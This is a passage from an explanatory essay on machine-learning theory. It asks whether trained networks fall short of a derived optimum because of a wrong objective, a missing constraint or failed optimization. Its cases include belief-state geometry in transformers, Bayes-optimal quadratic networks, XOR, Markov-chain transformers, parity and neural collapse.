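The formula fits well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the mixture of balls in an urn, with 72 combinations of task and network settings and 11 training runs for each. In regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. They fitted its three numbers on some combinations of training time and number of tasks, and the formula also worked on the others. It correctly predicted that the time before memorizing takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Leaving out any of the three fitted numbers made the results worse.

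A flexible curve could do some of this, but the complexities can't be chosen freely, because they come from compressing the predictors rather than from observing the network. This is an advantage over the penalties in the w = 0.8 example, whose sizes we chose to produce 0.8.

In three of the classification conditions, however, the compressed sizes led to the wrong prediction. The transformers memorized when there were few tasks, although the two predictors had nearly equal losses and sizes. In these conditions, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five, which improved the fit. They openly called this a workaround, and it affects only 3 of the 72 combinations. But the only basis for the factor of five is the mismatch it repairs, so by Maynard Smith's rule the improved fit isn't evidence for the factor.

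The exponent β has a similar weakness. It falls as Wurgaft and colleagues widen part of the transformer, and they suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. But they estimate β from how much the networks memorize, so their suggestion mostly restates the finding that wider networks memorize more. It would explain that finding if the penalty were measured independently. They call the assumed link between compressed size and complexity inside a transformer a crucial limitation, and propose replacing it with measures that depend on the architecture.

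The formula also combines the objective with a shortfall in training. An ideal Bayesian learner would use every training example fully, so the weight of evidence would grow in proportion to N. The researchers use N^(1−α) because gradient descent learns less from each example than an ideal learner. They therefore count this shortfall as part of rational behaviour, and we can't tell from a good fit how much of the mismatch comes from a preference for simplicity and how much from slow learning.

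Even with this allowance, training sometimes falls short. With a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps), the networks stopped moving towards the memorizing predictor before they reached it. Gradually reducing the learning rate could fix this, but in regression it worked when the rate had first risen over 500 steps and failed when the rate had risen over 5,000. A preference for simple predictors does not explain this difference.

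The account's successful predictions are good evidence that something like complexity belongs in its fitted objective, but much weaker evidence that training penalizes compressed file size raised to a fitted power.

### The best single network and the best average

A derivation can account for every label and penalty and still solve the wrong problem. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studies a student network that learns from examples labelled by a teacher network. The two networks have the same architecture, in which each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs and the output is the average over the hidden units. The teacher's weights are random and are not given to the student.

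The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the outputs of every possible set of teacher weights, in proportion to each set's probability given the examples. No method has a lower expected error on new examples. Maillard and colleagues derived a formula for this error in very large networks. Part of their argument was not rigorous, but *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) proved the result for labels with some added noise. A mistake in the formula is therefore unlikely to explain a mismatch.

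Gradient descent solves a different problem. It reduces the squared error on the training examples and ends with a single set of weights. When the labels contained no noise, the error of a single run on new examples was almost exactly twice the Bayes-optimal error. Averaging the results of 64 runs from different starting weights reduced the error to about the Bayes-optimal level.

Maillard and colleagues conjecture that each run of gradient descent effectively draws its weights at random from those that fit the training examples perfectly, which would explain the factor of two. Suppose that, given the training examples, the correct output for a new input has mean μ and variance v. Predicting μ gives an expected squared error of v. A network with randomly drawn weights instead predicts a random draw from the same distribution as the correct output. Its expected squared error is 2v, because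 the prediction varies as much as the correct output does.

In the noiseless case, then, a single run optimizes successfully. It reaches zero training loss, which is the same for every perfect fit. The student may also be unable to represent the Bayes-optimal predictor. The networks in these experiments had half as many hidden units as inputs, and representing an average of many such networks generally requires as many hidden units as inputs. So the derivation and training differ in the solutions they allow as well as in their objectives.

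### Noisy labels

With noise inside the teacher's hidden units, gradient descent did not reach the Bayes-optimal error, even after averaging over starting points. The average came close when there were few examples. With more than about 0.3d² examples, where d is the number of inputs (about 12,000 examples for 200 inputs), every starting point led to the same function, so averaging made no difference.

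The runs agreed on the function they learned, which is evidence against failed optimization, because runs stuck in separate local minima should end at different functions. This agreement doesn't rule out failure, since the training loss of a network this narrow could have local minima, and all the runs could have stopped at the same inferior one.

Studies of closely related networks make that less likely. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) analyzed students with at least as many hidden units as inputs and a penalty on large weights, a case where every local minimum is global. They calculated the error that the global minimum should give on new examples, and gradient descent matched it closely. The Bayes-optimal error comes from a separate formula, so a network can reach the global minimum and still have a higher error. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow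 for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) also covered narrower students. They gave evidence, though not a full proof, that training with a penalty converges to a global minimum, but also found that networks below a certain width end up with a higher loss than wider ones.

The training loss in Maillard and colleagues' experiments treats every label as exact, so it rewards the student for fitting noise. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses the noise level to discount the labels. Maillard and colleagues acknowledge that their loss leaves out the noise, and say they chose it because the units in ordinary neural networks are deterministic.

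In Maillard and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty on large weights increased the student's error, even though such a penalty discourages the student from fitting every fluctuation. Even a well-chosen penalty typically leads to the most probable set of weights, which may not give the best prediction. For example, a quantity might be 0 with probability 0.4, 1 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.3. Predicting the most probable value, 0, gives an expected squared error of 1.5, while predicting the mean, 0.9, gives 0.69.

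Penalties do better when judged by how fast the error falls with more data, which is a less demanding standard than matching the optimal error. In *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026), choosing either the best penalty or the best width made the error fall at the same rate as the Bayes-optimal error. This result is compatible with a persistent gap, because an error that is always three times the optimum also falls at the optimal rate.

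A wrong objective therefore better explains the noisy case, although nobody has ruled out that optimization also partly failed in the narrow students. To check, researchers could put the teacher's weights into the student, which has the same architecture, and calculate the training loss. If gradient descent reached a lower loss than the teacher's weights give, failure to find those weights doesn't explain the student's worse predictions on new examples.

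### Changing the suspected term

The strongest evidence that the objective was wrong comes from changing the suspected term and checking whether the solution changes as predicted. The compressed computation study is the clearest example because Bhagat and colleagues could change the mixing without changing the network. The test in which they continued training on the clean task matters most, because removing a term before training begins can also make a good solution harder to find.

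Researchers later removed the mixing and the residual connection and changed a different part of the same objective, raising each error to the fourth power instead of squaring it. They expected this to favour networks that spread their errors evenly. Two errors of 0.75 are worse than a single error of 1 if we add their squares (1.125 against 1), but better if we add their fourth powers (0.63 against 1). The network learned half the functions and ignored the rest when errors were squared, but learned all 100 about equally well with fourth powers. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect. So 50 neurons can jointly approximate 100 ReLUs, although the original network's low loss was not evidence of this.

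The regression experiments include a weaker test of this kind. When Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude, the threshold at which the network stopped memorizing fell consistently, as we would expect if some kind of penalty drives the change. Making their smaller network wider or deeper raised the threshold, which also fits. But a larger network can store more tasks as well as having a weaker complexity penalty, so the higher threshold could reflect a change in the objective or in what the network can compute.

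A sharper test would change the complexity of the training tasks and little else. Researchers could round the numbers in the training vectors so that the list compresses to a much smaller file while the losses of the two predictors stay almost the same. If compressed size is the right measure of complexity, networks should start memorizing sooner. If they take just as long, the fitted formula uses the wrong measure, however well it matches the existing runs.

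For the student networks, training should sample weights from the Bayesian distribution instead of minimizing the loss. It does this when the right amount of random noise is added to each step and the penalty and width match the teacher. Martin and colleagues work out this connection for their version of the problem. The average of many such samples should then reach the Bayes-optimal error even when the labels are noisy. If it did not, training probably had not run long enough to explore the possible weights, which would be a failure of optimization rather than of the objective.

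## When was a constraint missing?

A derivation can have the right objective and still leave out a constraint. Piotrowski and colleagues found an example in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. The networks' final activations matched the optimal solution, but their activations halfway through did not, and the researchers traced the difference to limits on what an attention layer can compute.

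### Beliefs about a hidden state

The sequences come from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unobserved states and emits a visible symbol, or token, at each step. The one in this study, Mess3, has three states and three matching tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x or moves to each of the other two with probability x. It then emits the token matching the resulting state with probability α, or each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, it stays put 70% of the time and emits the matching token 60% of the time.

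An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can still give a probability to each state. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state, η. After a token z, Bayes' rule changes it to

η′ = ηM_z / sum(ηM_z).

M_z is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source moves from state i to state j and emits z. Multiplying η by this table gives the joint probability of each new state and the token z. The denominator is the sum of these three probabilities, so dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one.

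Before any tokens arrive, each state has probability 1/3. At the settings above, one A raises the probability of state A to 0.6. The source may then move, which lowers this to 0.48 before the next token. A second A raises it to 0.735.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained on Mess3 would contain this pattern. They reasoned that a network can predict as well as possible only if it distinguishes any two histories that imply different futures.

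The residual stream is the list of numbers, 64 in this network, that each position carries from layer to layer. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from these numbers to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the fractal collapsed to a point.

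Mess3 is an easy test in that its best next-token probabilities form the same triangle of beliefs, shrunk towards the centre to 22% of its size at the settings above. A network that predicts tokens well will therefore contain something close to the fractal whether or not it tracks hidden states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompted Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model, with sequences from several hidden Markov models. For every source except Mess3, the model's activations revealed the beliefs better than the correct next-token probabilities did.

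Shai and colleagues had stronger evidence from a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Different beliefs about this source often imply the same next-token probabilities. Yet distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they followed distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this pattern only when they combined activations from all the layers.

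### What one attention layer can add up

Bayes' rule processes the tokens in order, and each update starts from the belief the last one produced. An attention layer processes all the earlier positions at once. It calculates a value vector from each position, multiplies each by an attention weight, and adds up the results. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. In the first layer, a position's value vector depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence.

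Piotrowski and colleagues wrote a version of belief updating that fits this form:

r = π + Σₙ [b(zₙ)Tⁿ − π].

Here π is the belief before any evidence, 1/3 for each state. The token n places back is zₙ, and the sum runs from the current token, n = 0, to the start of the sequence. The term b(z) is the belief of someone who has seen only the token z, which is πM_z / sum(πM_z). T is the table of probabilities for moving between states, so multiplying by Tⁿ carries that belief forward n steps. Subtracting π leaves the correction due to that token. Each token therefore contributes the correction it would make if it were the only token anyone had seen. (The paper's main text calculates b(z) in a slightly different way from its appendix, but for Mess3 this changes only the size of the pattern and not its shape.)

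After two tokens, at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the two formulas give state A these values:

| Earlier token, later token | Full update | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| B, A | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| A, B | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| B, B | 0.133 | 0.127 |

Under the full update, changing the earlier token from B to A adds 0.222 if the later token is A, but 0.183 if it is B. The constrained update is a sum of separate contributions from each token, so the effect of the earlier token cannot depend on the later one, and the same change adds 0.22 in both cases.

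The gap grows with sequence length. After a long run of As, the full update settles at 0.82 and the constrained one at 0.93. With α = 0.9, the constrained value reaches 1.21 after only two As, which is too large to be a probability.

### What the networks did

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate single-layer transformer on about 15 million tokens for each pair of α and x, and recorded its activations for every sequence of up to ten tokens. After the attention layer, each network has an MLP, a block of neurons that transforms each position's numbers separately and can change the pattern in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

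After attention but before the MLP, the activations formed a fractal resembling that of the constrained update. After the MLP, they formed the fractal of the full update. The original study had looked only at activations after MLPs, according to Simplex (2025), the research organization where Shai and Riechers work.

The constrained formula also gives the rate at which a token's influence should fade. One step of T shrinks any departure from π by a factor of 1 − 3x, which is the probability of staying in a state minus the probability of moving to a particular other one. A token n places back should therefore count (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as much as the current one. At x = 0.15, the current token and the three before it have relative weights of 1, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The trained network's attention faded with distance at this rate and hardly depended on which tokens were in the input.

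Matching the formula to the attention layer's sum term by term gives two further predictions. All value vectors for the same token should point in the same direction, and they should be shorter where the attention weight is larger, because only the product of the two affects the result. Both predictions held in the trained network. The second position gave the first an unusually large weight for neighbouring positions, and the first position's value vectors were correspondingly short.

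### When the weight should be negative

If x is above 1/3, the source is less likely to stay in its state than to move to any particular other state, so evidence that it was in state A one step ago is evidence that it is in a different state now. At x = 0.5 it never stays in the same state, 1 − 3x is −0.5, and the weights should be 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125.

A single attention head cannot produce these weights. Its attention weights can't be negative, and its value vectors for A all point in the same direction, so it cannot add A's correction at some distances and subtract it at others. But a layer can have several heads, each with its own attention weights and value vectors, and it adds their outputs. Two heads can solve the problem if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one attends to tokens at even distances and the other to those at odd distances. Within each head, the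 weight should be multiplied by (1 − 3x)² for every two places of distance, which is 0.25 at x = 0.5.

The trained networks behaved this way. When x was above 1/3, single-head networks captured only part of the belief pattern and predicted less well. Two-head networks recovered the pattern. Their heads had opposite value vectors, and their attention combined to produce the predicted alternation. One layer with two heads was enough for good predictions at every setting tested.

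A second head also gives the network more weights to train, so better predictions alone would be modest evidence. The way the heads divided the work is much harder to explain by extra capacity. The formula also implies that the benefit of a second head should vary with x, which can be tested. At x = 1/3 the source picks its next state without regard to the present one, so earlier tokens are useless. Just above 1/3 they carry very little information, so a second head should barely improve predictions. The improvement should grow as x approaches 0.5.

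### How well does the formula fit?

Piotrowski and colleagues show most of the fit in plots. They report that the pattern after attention closely matches the prediction when α is between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually departs from it outside that range. Simplex says the pattern matches well, "though not perfectly".

The formula puts all the points after attention on a flat plane. In the four settings for which the paper gives figures, the best-fitting plane captured 80% to 89% of the variation in the activations, so they also varied in ways the formula doesn't predict. The formula correctly predicts the line along which each token's embedding lies (the embedding is the vector that represents the token on entering the network), but for the first two positions the vectors point opposite to the predicted direction. The researchers say they don't know why.

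The predicted lengths of the value vectors and embeddings also depend on the network itself, because the researchers put its measured attention weights into the formula. A good match therefore shows that the parts of the network fit together as the theory requires, but not that the theory can predict every part from x and α alone.

### Did the constraint predict anything new?

The fractal after attention was a surprise, and an earlier workshop paper by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, had already linked it to constrained updating. The full paper acknowledges that the researchers had also seen the attention weights fade at roughly (1 − 3x)ⁿ before they derived the exact form. The agreement encouraged them to assume that attention carries out the constrained update.

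By Maynard Smith's rule, the first fractals and the fading attention should count only as weak evidence. The value vectors and the division of labour between two heads are better evidence. The paper doesn't record which of these the researchers worked out before looking, but they follow from the formula without any new assumption chosen to produce them.

The constraint also has independent support. The definition of attention specifies that the weights are never negative and that the layer adds up separate value vectors, so nobody had to infer these limits from the fractal. A biologist, by contrast, would need another experiment to establish that a bird can't distinguish two kinds of food.

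However, the formula is not necessarily the optimum under that constraint, because the researchers did not search for the sum with the lowest loss. They calculated each correction as if no other token existed, but nearby tokens often carry overlapping evidence, which the sum counts twice. For example, at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the formula gives the earlier of the last two tokens 0.55 times the weight of the later one. The weighted sum of those two tokens that estimates the hidden state with the least squared error uses a ratio of 0.49.

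The attention layer doesn't have to produce the best estimate either, because the MLP can correct distortions afterwards. The MLP could presumably work with many different sums. The constraint therefore explains why this attention layer's output isn't the exact belief state, but not why gradient descent arrives at this particular sum, which Piotrowski and colleagues leave open.

The formula also fails on the source with two random bits and a third that depends on them. In this source, a single bit gives no information about the hidden state one step later, so the correction from every earlier token is zero. A network whose attention followed the formula would use only the current bit and could never predict the third. The same theory of optimal prediction still applies, and attention has the same limits, but the earlier tokens are informative only in combination, so adding their separate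 corrections no longer approximates the belief.

### Was there a failed prediction in the first place?

The unconstrained theory made no definite prediction about the middle of the network. Shai and colleagues wrote that the theory does not determine which layer represents the beliefs, and the two-random-bits network represented them across several layers. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the two-random-bits task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require a linear representation. The fractal after attention contradicted only the natural guess that a network that ends up with the right beliefs will have them at every stage.

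This makes the case different from the dung flies, where the model's definite prediction was wrong. Adding the constraint extended the theory to a part of the network that it had not covered. The single-head networks with x above 1/3 are a more ordinary mismatch, because their predictions were worse than the optimum and adding a second head largely corrected them.

Larger networks can overcome the limits of a single attention layer. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters tracked another hidden Markov model. On sequences of 20 tokens, the length used in training, the uncertainty in its predictions differed from the exact Bayesian value by an average of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50 tokens, the error was still only 0.029 bits. In the published version of the Mess3 study, Piotrowski and colleagues also examined networks with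 several layers and found that later layers refine the constrained beliefs. A researcher who applied the one-layer constraint to a whole language model would make the opposite mistake of ruling out solutions that the network can compute.

### Limits that a researcher can choose

Psychologists have a general procedure for including a thinker's limits in the derivation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy as the one, among those a brain can carry out, that maximizes

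expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

They don't assume that people solve this problem in their heads. Evolution, development and learning have usually found a good strategy already, which may be a simple rule of thumb.

The analysis has five steps. Researchers describe the problem the mind is solving, propose which operations it can use and what resources those operations need, derive the best strategy, compare its predictions with data, and revise the problem or the limits if the predictions are far off. The last step is much like Maynard Smith's practice and is open to Lewontin's complaint, here applied to limits that researchers choose after seeing the behaviour.

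Suppose each glance at a scene points to the right answer 70% of the time, and a person takes several independent glances and goes with the majority. The majority is right 78.4% of the time with three glances and 83.7% with five. If a right answer is worth one point, we can call taking three glances optimal by assuming a penalty of between about 0.026 and 0.042 points per glance. A higher penalty would make one glance optimal too. We could test the assumed penalty by doubling the reward for a right answer. If the penalty per glance stays the same, the person who took three should now take at least five.

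Lieder and Griffiths guard against endless revision by letting researchers stop once they have made a reasonable attempt to model the limits accurately from the available evidence, even if behaviour still departs substantially from the prediction. For example, they accept a finding that people making simple perceptual judgments gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. They also say it is too early to know how close people come to making the best use of their resources. The stopping rule is sensible, but it relies on often thin evidence about how much time and effort thinking takes, and researchers have to judge for themselves when their assumptions are realistic enough.

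Their formula distinguishes the set of strategies a brain can carry out, which is a constraint, from the penalty for using one, which is part of the objective. The ban on negative attention weights is a constraint and contains no number to adjust. The complexity penalty that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to their transformers is part of the objective, even though they too describe their networks as adapting rationally to computational limits.

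### Testing a limit by removing it

Researchers can often relax a suspected constraint on a network easily, but sometimes the mismatch remains afterward. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden sources, three of them versions of Mess3. The transformers were trained only on which of 432 combined tokens came next, with nothing to indicate that each token had five parts.

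The researchers derived two ways to represent beliefs about such a source. Each of the source's five parts has three hidden states, so a joint representation covers 3⁵ = 243 combinations and varies in 242 dimensions. A factored representation tracks each part separately in two dimensions, so it needs only ten.

The saving can mean losing information about how variables are related. For example, two hidden switches might be either both on or both off, with equal probability. A joint representation can record this, but a factored one records only that each switch has a 50% chance of being on, so it treats all four combinations as equally likely.

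When the parts were independent, a factored representation allowed optimal prediction, and the networks learned one. About ten dimensions captured 95% of the variation in their activations, whereas the joint representation would need 135. The researchers then mixed in dynamics that tied the parts together, so that only the joint representation allowed optimal prediction. The networks still learned the factored representation first and added dimensions gradually as training continued.

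The main networks carried 120 numbers at each position, fewer than the 242 dimensions of the full joint representation. To test whether this shortage mattered, the researchers also trained networks with 480 numbers per position, and the results were qualitatively similar. A shortage of dimensions can't explain why those larger networks began by factoring.

The researchers conclude that training favours factored representations even when they make predictions worse, which would make this preference part of the effective objective. But the networks' representations became less factored as training went on, so an early measurement would also reflect incomplete training.

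## When did training fail to reach an available optimum?

Some networks, such as the transformers trained on five-part tokens, keep moving towards the optimum as training continues. Others stop improving even though a better solution is available. To diagnose an optimization failure, researchers have to show that the same architecture can implement a solution with a lower loss, including every penalty, and that training does not find it.

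### What each test can show

Setting the weights by hand is the most direct way to show that a better solution exists, and it lets researchers calculate the full loss, including any penalty on the weights. The penalty matters because hand-set weights are often large. Suppose they lower the prediction loss by 0.05, but the sum of their squares is 1,000 higher than for the trained weights. If the penalty is 0.0001 times the sum of squares, it adds 0.1 more to the loss of the hand-set weights. The trained network then has the lower total loss, so training did not fail by missing the hand-set solution.

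Researchers can also start training at the hand-set weights, as in the restart test for the one-weight network. If the weights move away from those values, the stated objective may be wrong, but the training steps may also be too large. For example, the loss 50(w − 1)² has a narrow minimum at w = 1. With a learning rate of 0.03, each step multiplies the distance from 1 by −2, so a network that starts at 1.001 moves further from the best weight with every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 1 in one step.

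Training for longer separates slow runs from stuck ones, although no finite run can prove that the loss would never have fallen. Repeating the run with other seeds also helps, because if one seed reaches the better solution, nobody needs to construct it by hand. Failures are less informative, since ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

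Widening the network gives training more random starting directions, but it also makes new solutions possible. So if a wide network succeeds where a narrow one doesn't, that is evidence of a training failure only if the narrow network could have implemented the same solution.

### Too few units at the start

In the XOR problem, a network receives two inputs, each 1 or −1, and has to output a positive number if they are equal and a negative number if they differ. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, analyzed networks of the form

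N(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(wᵢ·x) − ReLU(uᵢ·x)],

with k positive neurons wᵢ and k negative neurons uᵢ. Training adjusts these vectors, and the loss is zero once the output for each of the four possible inputs has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

The smallest sufficient network has k = 2. Setting the positive neurons to (½, ½) and (−½, −½) and the negative ones to (½, −½) and (−½, ½) gives the right outputs with zero loss. Yet Brutzkus and Globerson proved that gradient descent from small random weights fails at k = 2 with probability at least 0.75.

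A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for an input gets no gradient from that input. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) point in opposite directions, so each positive neuron starts out responding to exactly one of them. Both respond to the same one with probability one half. Training cannot fix this, because the input they both miss gives them no gradient and the updates from the other three inputs never turn them towards it. The negative neurons can miss one of their two inputs in the same way, also with probability one half. All four inputs therefore have a neuron of the right kind in only a quarter of runs.

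With k neurons of each kind, the chance of neglecting at least one input is

1 − (1 − 2^(1−k))²,

which is 0.75 at k = 2, 0.44 at k = 3 and about 0.00003 at k = 17. Covering every input does not by itself guarantee success, but Brutzkus and Globerson proved that for any k above 16, gradient descent reaches zero loss with probability of at least 99.7%, in at most 31 steps.

The wide network's solution is also available to the narrow one. Its vectors cluster around the same four directions as the hand-set ones, and several ReLU neurons pointing in exactly the same direction compute the same thing as one neuron with a longer vector. XOR is an unusually clean case because we know the better solution, its loss is zero with no penalties to add, and there is a proof that training usually misses it.

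Brutzkus and Globerson also studied longer inputs made of many pairs, where the network has to detect whether any pair has equal signs. Small networks could reach a global minimum of the training loss and still make more errors on new inputs than large ones, because they had not learned a pattern that they didn't need to fit the training examples. Training did minimize the loss in those runs, but several solutions tied for the minimum, and it found one that generalizes worse than others.

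Later work has made tests that vary width harder to interpret. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) found that wider versions of a model classifier tended to end at a higher loss than narrow ones, although the better solution was available at every width considered.

### A local minimum near the starting weights

Some single-layer transformers ignore the previous bit of a sequence even though using it would lower their loss, as on the bit source that switches 90% of the time. Let p be the probability that a 1 follows a 0, and q the probability that a 0 follows a 1. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva and colleagues proved that there is a bad local minimum where the network ignores the previous bit if p + q is greater than 1 and the network has tied weights, meaning that it uses the same vector to encode an input bit and to read out its prediction. Tying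 weights is common in large language models.

At p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, tied networks often gave the next bit a 38% chance of being 1, the overall frequency of 1s, whatever the current bit was. This solution has a loss of 0.666 nats, and the minimum is 0.619. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the same architecture reached the minimum loss for those values.

The two-weight version of the network shows how training gets trapped. A current bit of 1 instead of 0 changes the network's log-odds for the next 1 by

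e²(1 + 2w|w|).

When p + q is greater than 1, a 1 makes another 1 less likely, so this number should be negative. Since e² can't be negative, the bracket has to be, which requires w to be below −0.707. But training normally starts with small weights, so the bracket starts close to 1. Increasing the size of e then pushes the predictions in the wrong direction, so gradient descent shrinks e to zero, and the network stops using its input.

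Without weight tying, e² becomes a product of two separate weights, which can have opposite signs. Moving them apart immediately lowers the loss, so the local minimum becomes a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions but not in others. The untied networks reached the global minimum for every source that Makkuva and colleagues tried.

In *Local to Global*, Makkuva and colleagues added the role of the starting weights. They found that bad local minima also exist when p + q is less than 1, but only where w is below −0.707, and small random weights don't start there. They also proved that the quantity

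e² − w² − sign(w) ln|w|

stays constant during training if the steps are infinitely small. It becomes infinite at w = 0, so w can never change sign. If p + q is greater than 1, a run that starts with a positive w therefore has no route to the optimum, however long it lasts. A run that starts at w = −0.1 gets there only if e is larger than about 1.21 in either direction, while at w = −0.5 it needs only 0.31. Choosing better starting weights is thus another way to avoid the trap, and it leaves the architecture and the loss alone.

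Adding layers also helped. Networks with two or more layers first plateaued at the same loss as the solution that ignores its input, then dropped to the minimum after more training. Anyone who stopped training during the plateau would have wrongly concluded that the network was stuck.

Adding layers did not help when the next bit depended on the bit before last. Makkuva and colleagues tried many settings, with tied and untied weights, and the networks still predicted only the overall frequency of 1s. The networks learned the right probabilities when attention was limited to recent bits, at most about 50 for a single-layer network and fewer for deeper ones.

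That remedy is informative because it restricts what the network can compute. A transformer with full attention can approximate the same solution by giving distant bits almost no weight, so a good solution was probably available and training failed to find it. Hand-set weights that implement this solution in the full network would strengthen the case.

Researchers have since constructed solutions for harder versions of the task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent a predictor for sequences in which the next symbol depends on any fixed number of earlier ones. However, the researchers studied training with part of the network fixed at its optimal weights, so their results do not show that training from a random start would reach the solution. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) gives a formula for the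 global minimum when a network must learn switching probabilities from examples in its input. The formula comes from rewriting the loss in terms of three numbers, so using it as a target also requires knowing whether actual weights can produce those numbers.

### Solutions that are hard to find or keep

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. Transformers have great difficulty learning this function on long strings. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computed parity at any length, but they could not get training to find such a solution. A small change to one of the hand-set weights greatly increased the loss.

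Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this fragility affects every transformer that computes parity, not only the hand-built one. They measured a function's sensitivity by counting how many single-bit changes would alter the answer, averaged over all inputs. For a string of n bits, parity has sensitivity n, because changing any bit changes the answer. A majority vote has sensitivity proportional to √n, and a function that reports only the first bit has sensitivity 1.

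Attention averages over positions, so the influence of one bit shrinks as the string grows. If each bit is 1 or −1, flipping one bit in a string of 100 changes the average by only 0.02. A transformer can magnify such differences with layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size, but this also magnifies the effect of any small error in the weights.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers transformers that are much wider than they are deep. If such a network computes parity, then on long enough strings a tiny random change to its weights will change its outputs by an average squared amount close to 1 or more. The correct outputs are 1 and −1, so a network that ignored its input and always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of 1, and the altered network may do no better.

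The theorem concerns very long strings and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It describes the shape of the loss around a solution but does not prove that gradient descent will fail to reach it. Training sometimes succeeds on short strings. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on strings of 4 to 30 bits, discarded the runs that did not converge, and found that the minima for parity became steadily sharper as length increased. The minima for majority vote and for the first bit were far flatter and changed little with length. In 39 successful runs at length 25, the loss dropped suddenly just as the sharpness jumped, as we would expect if training had to find a narrow minimum.

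Parity becomes much easier if the network can write down intermediate answers. It then computes the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. With this change, Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness even at lengths of around 300. The experiment supports their explanation, but it changes the task, so it doesn't show that the original network could have learned parity with longer training.

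Training on parity could fail for two reasons. It may never find the narrow valley, or its bias towards flat minima may be strong enough that it leaves the valley even when it starts there. In the second case, flatness belongs in the effective objective. Starting from the hand-set weights with several learning rates would help to distinguish the two. If the network stays in the valley at the learning rate that fails from a random start, the problem is finding the valley. If it leaves for a flatter solution with a higher loss, and stays only when the steps are much smaller, the step size is causing the bias towards flatness.

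*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) makes a related argument about other functions of bits. It combines two earlier findings about parity. Transformers can be constructed to compute it, but they have difficulty learning it because the loss oscillates strongly near some of the key weights. In another construction, the MLP memorizes which counts are even. The answer flips each time the count increases by one, so the MLP must compute a rapidly oscillating function. The researchers argue that functions depending on larger combinations of bits need larger weights and sharper oscillations, and should therefore have sharper minima.

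### Neural collapse: a match for the wrong reason

Researchers may also conclude too quickly that training succeeded. In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported a pattern in trained image classifiers that they named neural collapse. Near the end of training, all the training images in a class produce almost the same activations just before the last layer. The class averages spread out as symmetrically as possible, with the same angle between every pair. For three classes the angle is 120 degrees, and for ten it is about 96. Others found a similar pattern in earlier layers and called it deep neural collapse.

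Theorists explained the pattern with the unconstrained features model, which leaves out most of the network and treats the last layer's weights and the activations entering that layer as variables to be optimized freely. Collapse has the lowest loss in this model. Researchers then added more layers and found that collapse was still optimal in several special cases, such as two layers or two classes. Trained networks matched the derived optimum, so it seemed reasonable to think that they collapse because collapse is optimal.

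Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2024 that deep neural collapse is no longer optimal with more layers and classes. In a model with ReLU layers, squared error and a penalty on large weights, they constructed solutions with a lower loss than deep neural collapse for three layers and at least ten classes, or for four or more layers and at least six classes. It is still optimal for images of the same class to share their activations before the last layer, but arranging the classes symmetrically makes the loss higher than it needs to be.

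The better solutions have low rank, meaning that the class averages vary in fewer independent directions. If m linear layers in a row have to multiply a signal by s, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

m·s^(2/m).

With one layer, the penalty for multiplying by 4 is 16 times the penalty for multiplying by 1. With four layers, it is only twice as large. The penalty in a deep network therefore depends mostly on the number of directions the network uses, and a few strong directions incur a smaller penalty than many weak ones. For ten classes, the construction assigns each class to a different pair chosen from five items. The middle layers then need only five directions, while collapse would require ten.

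### Which solution did training find?

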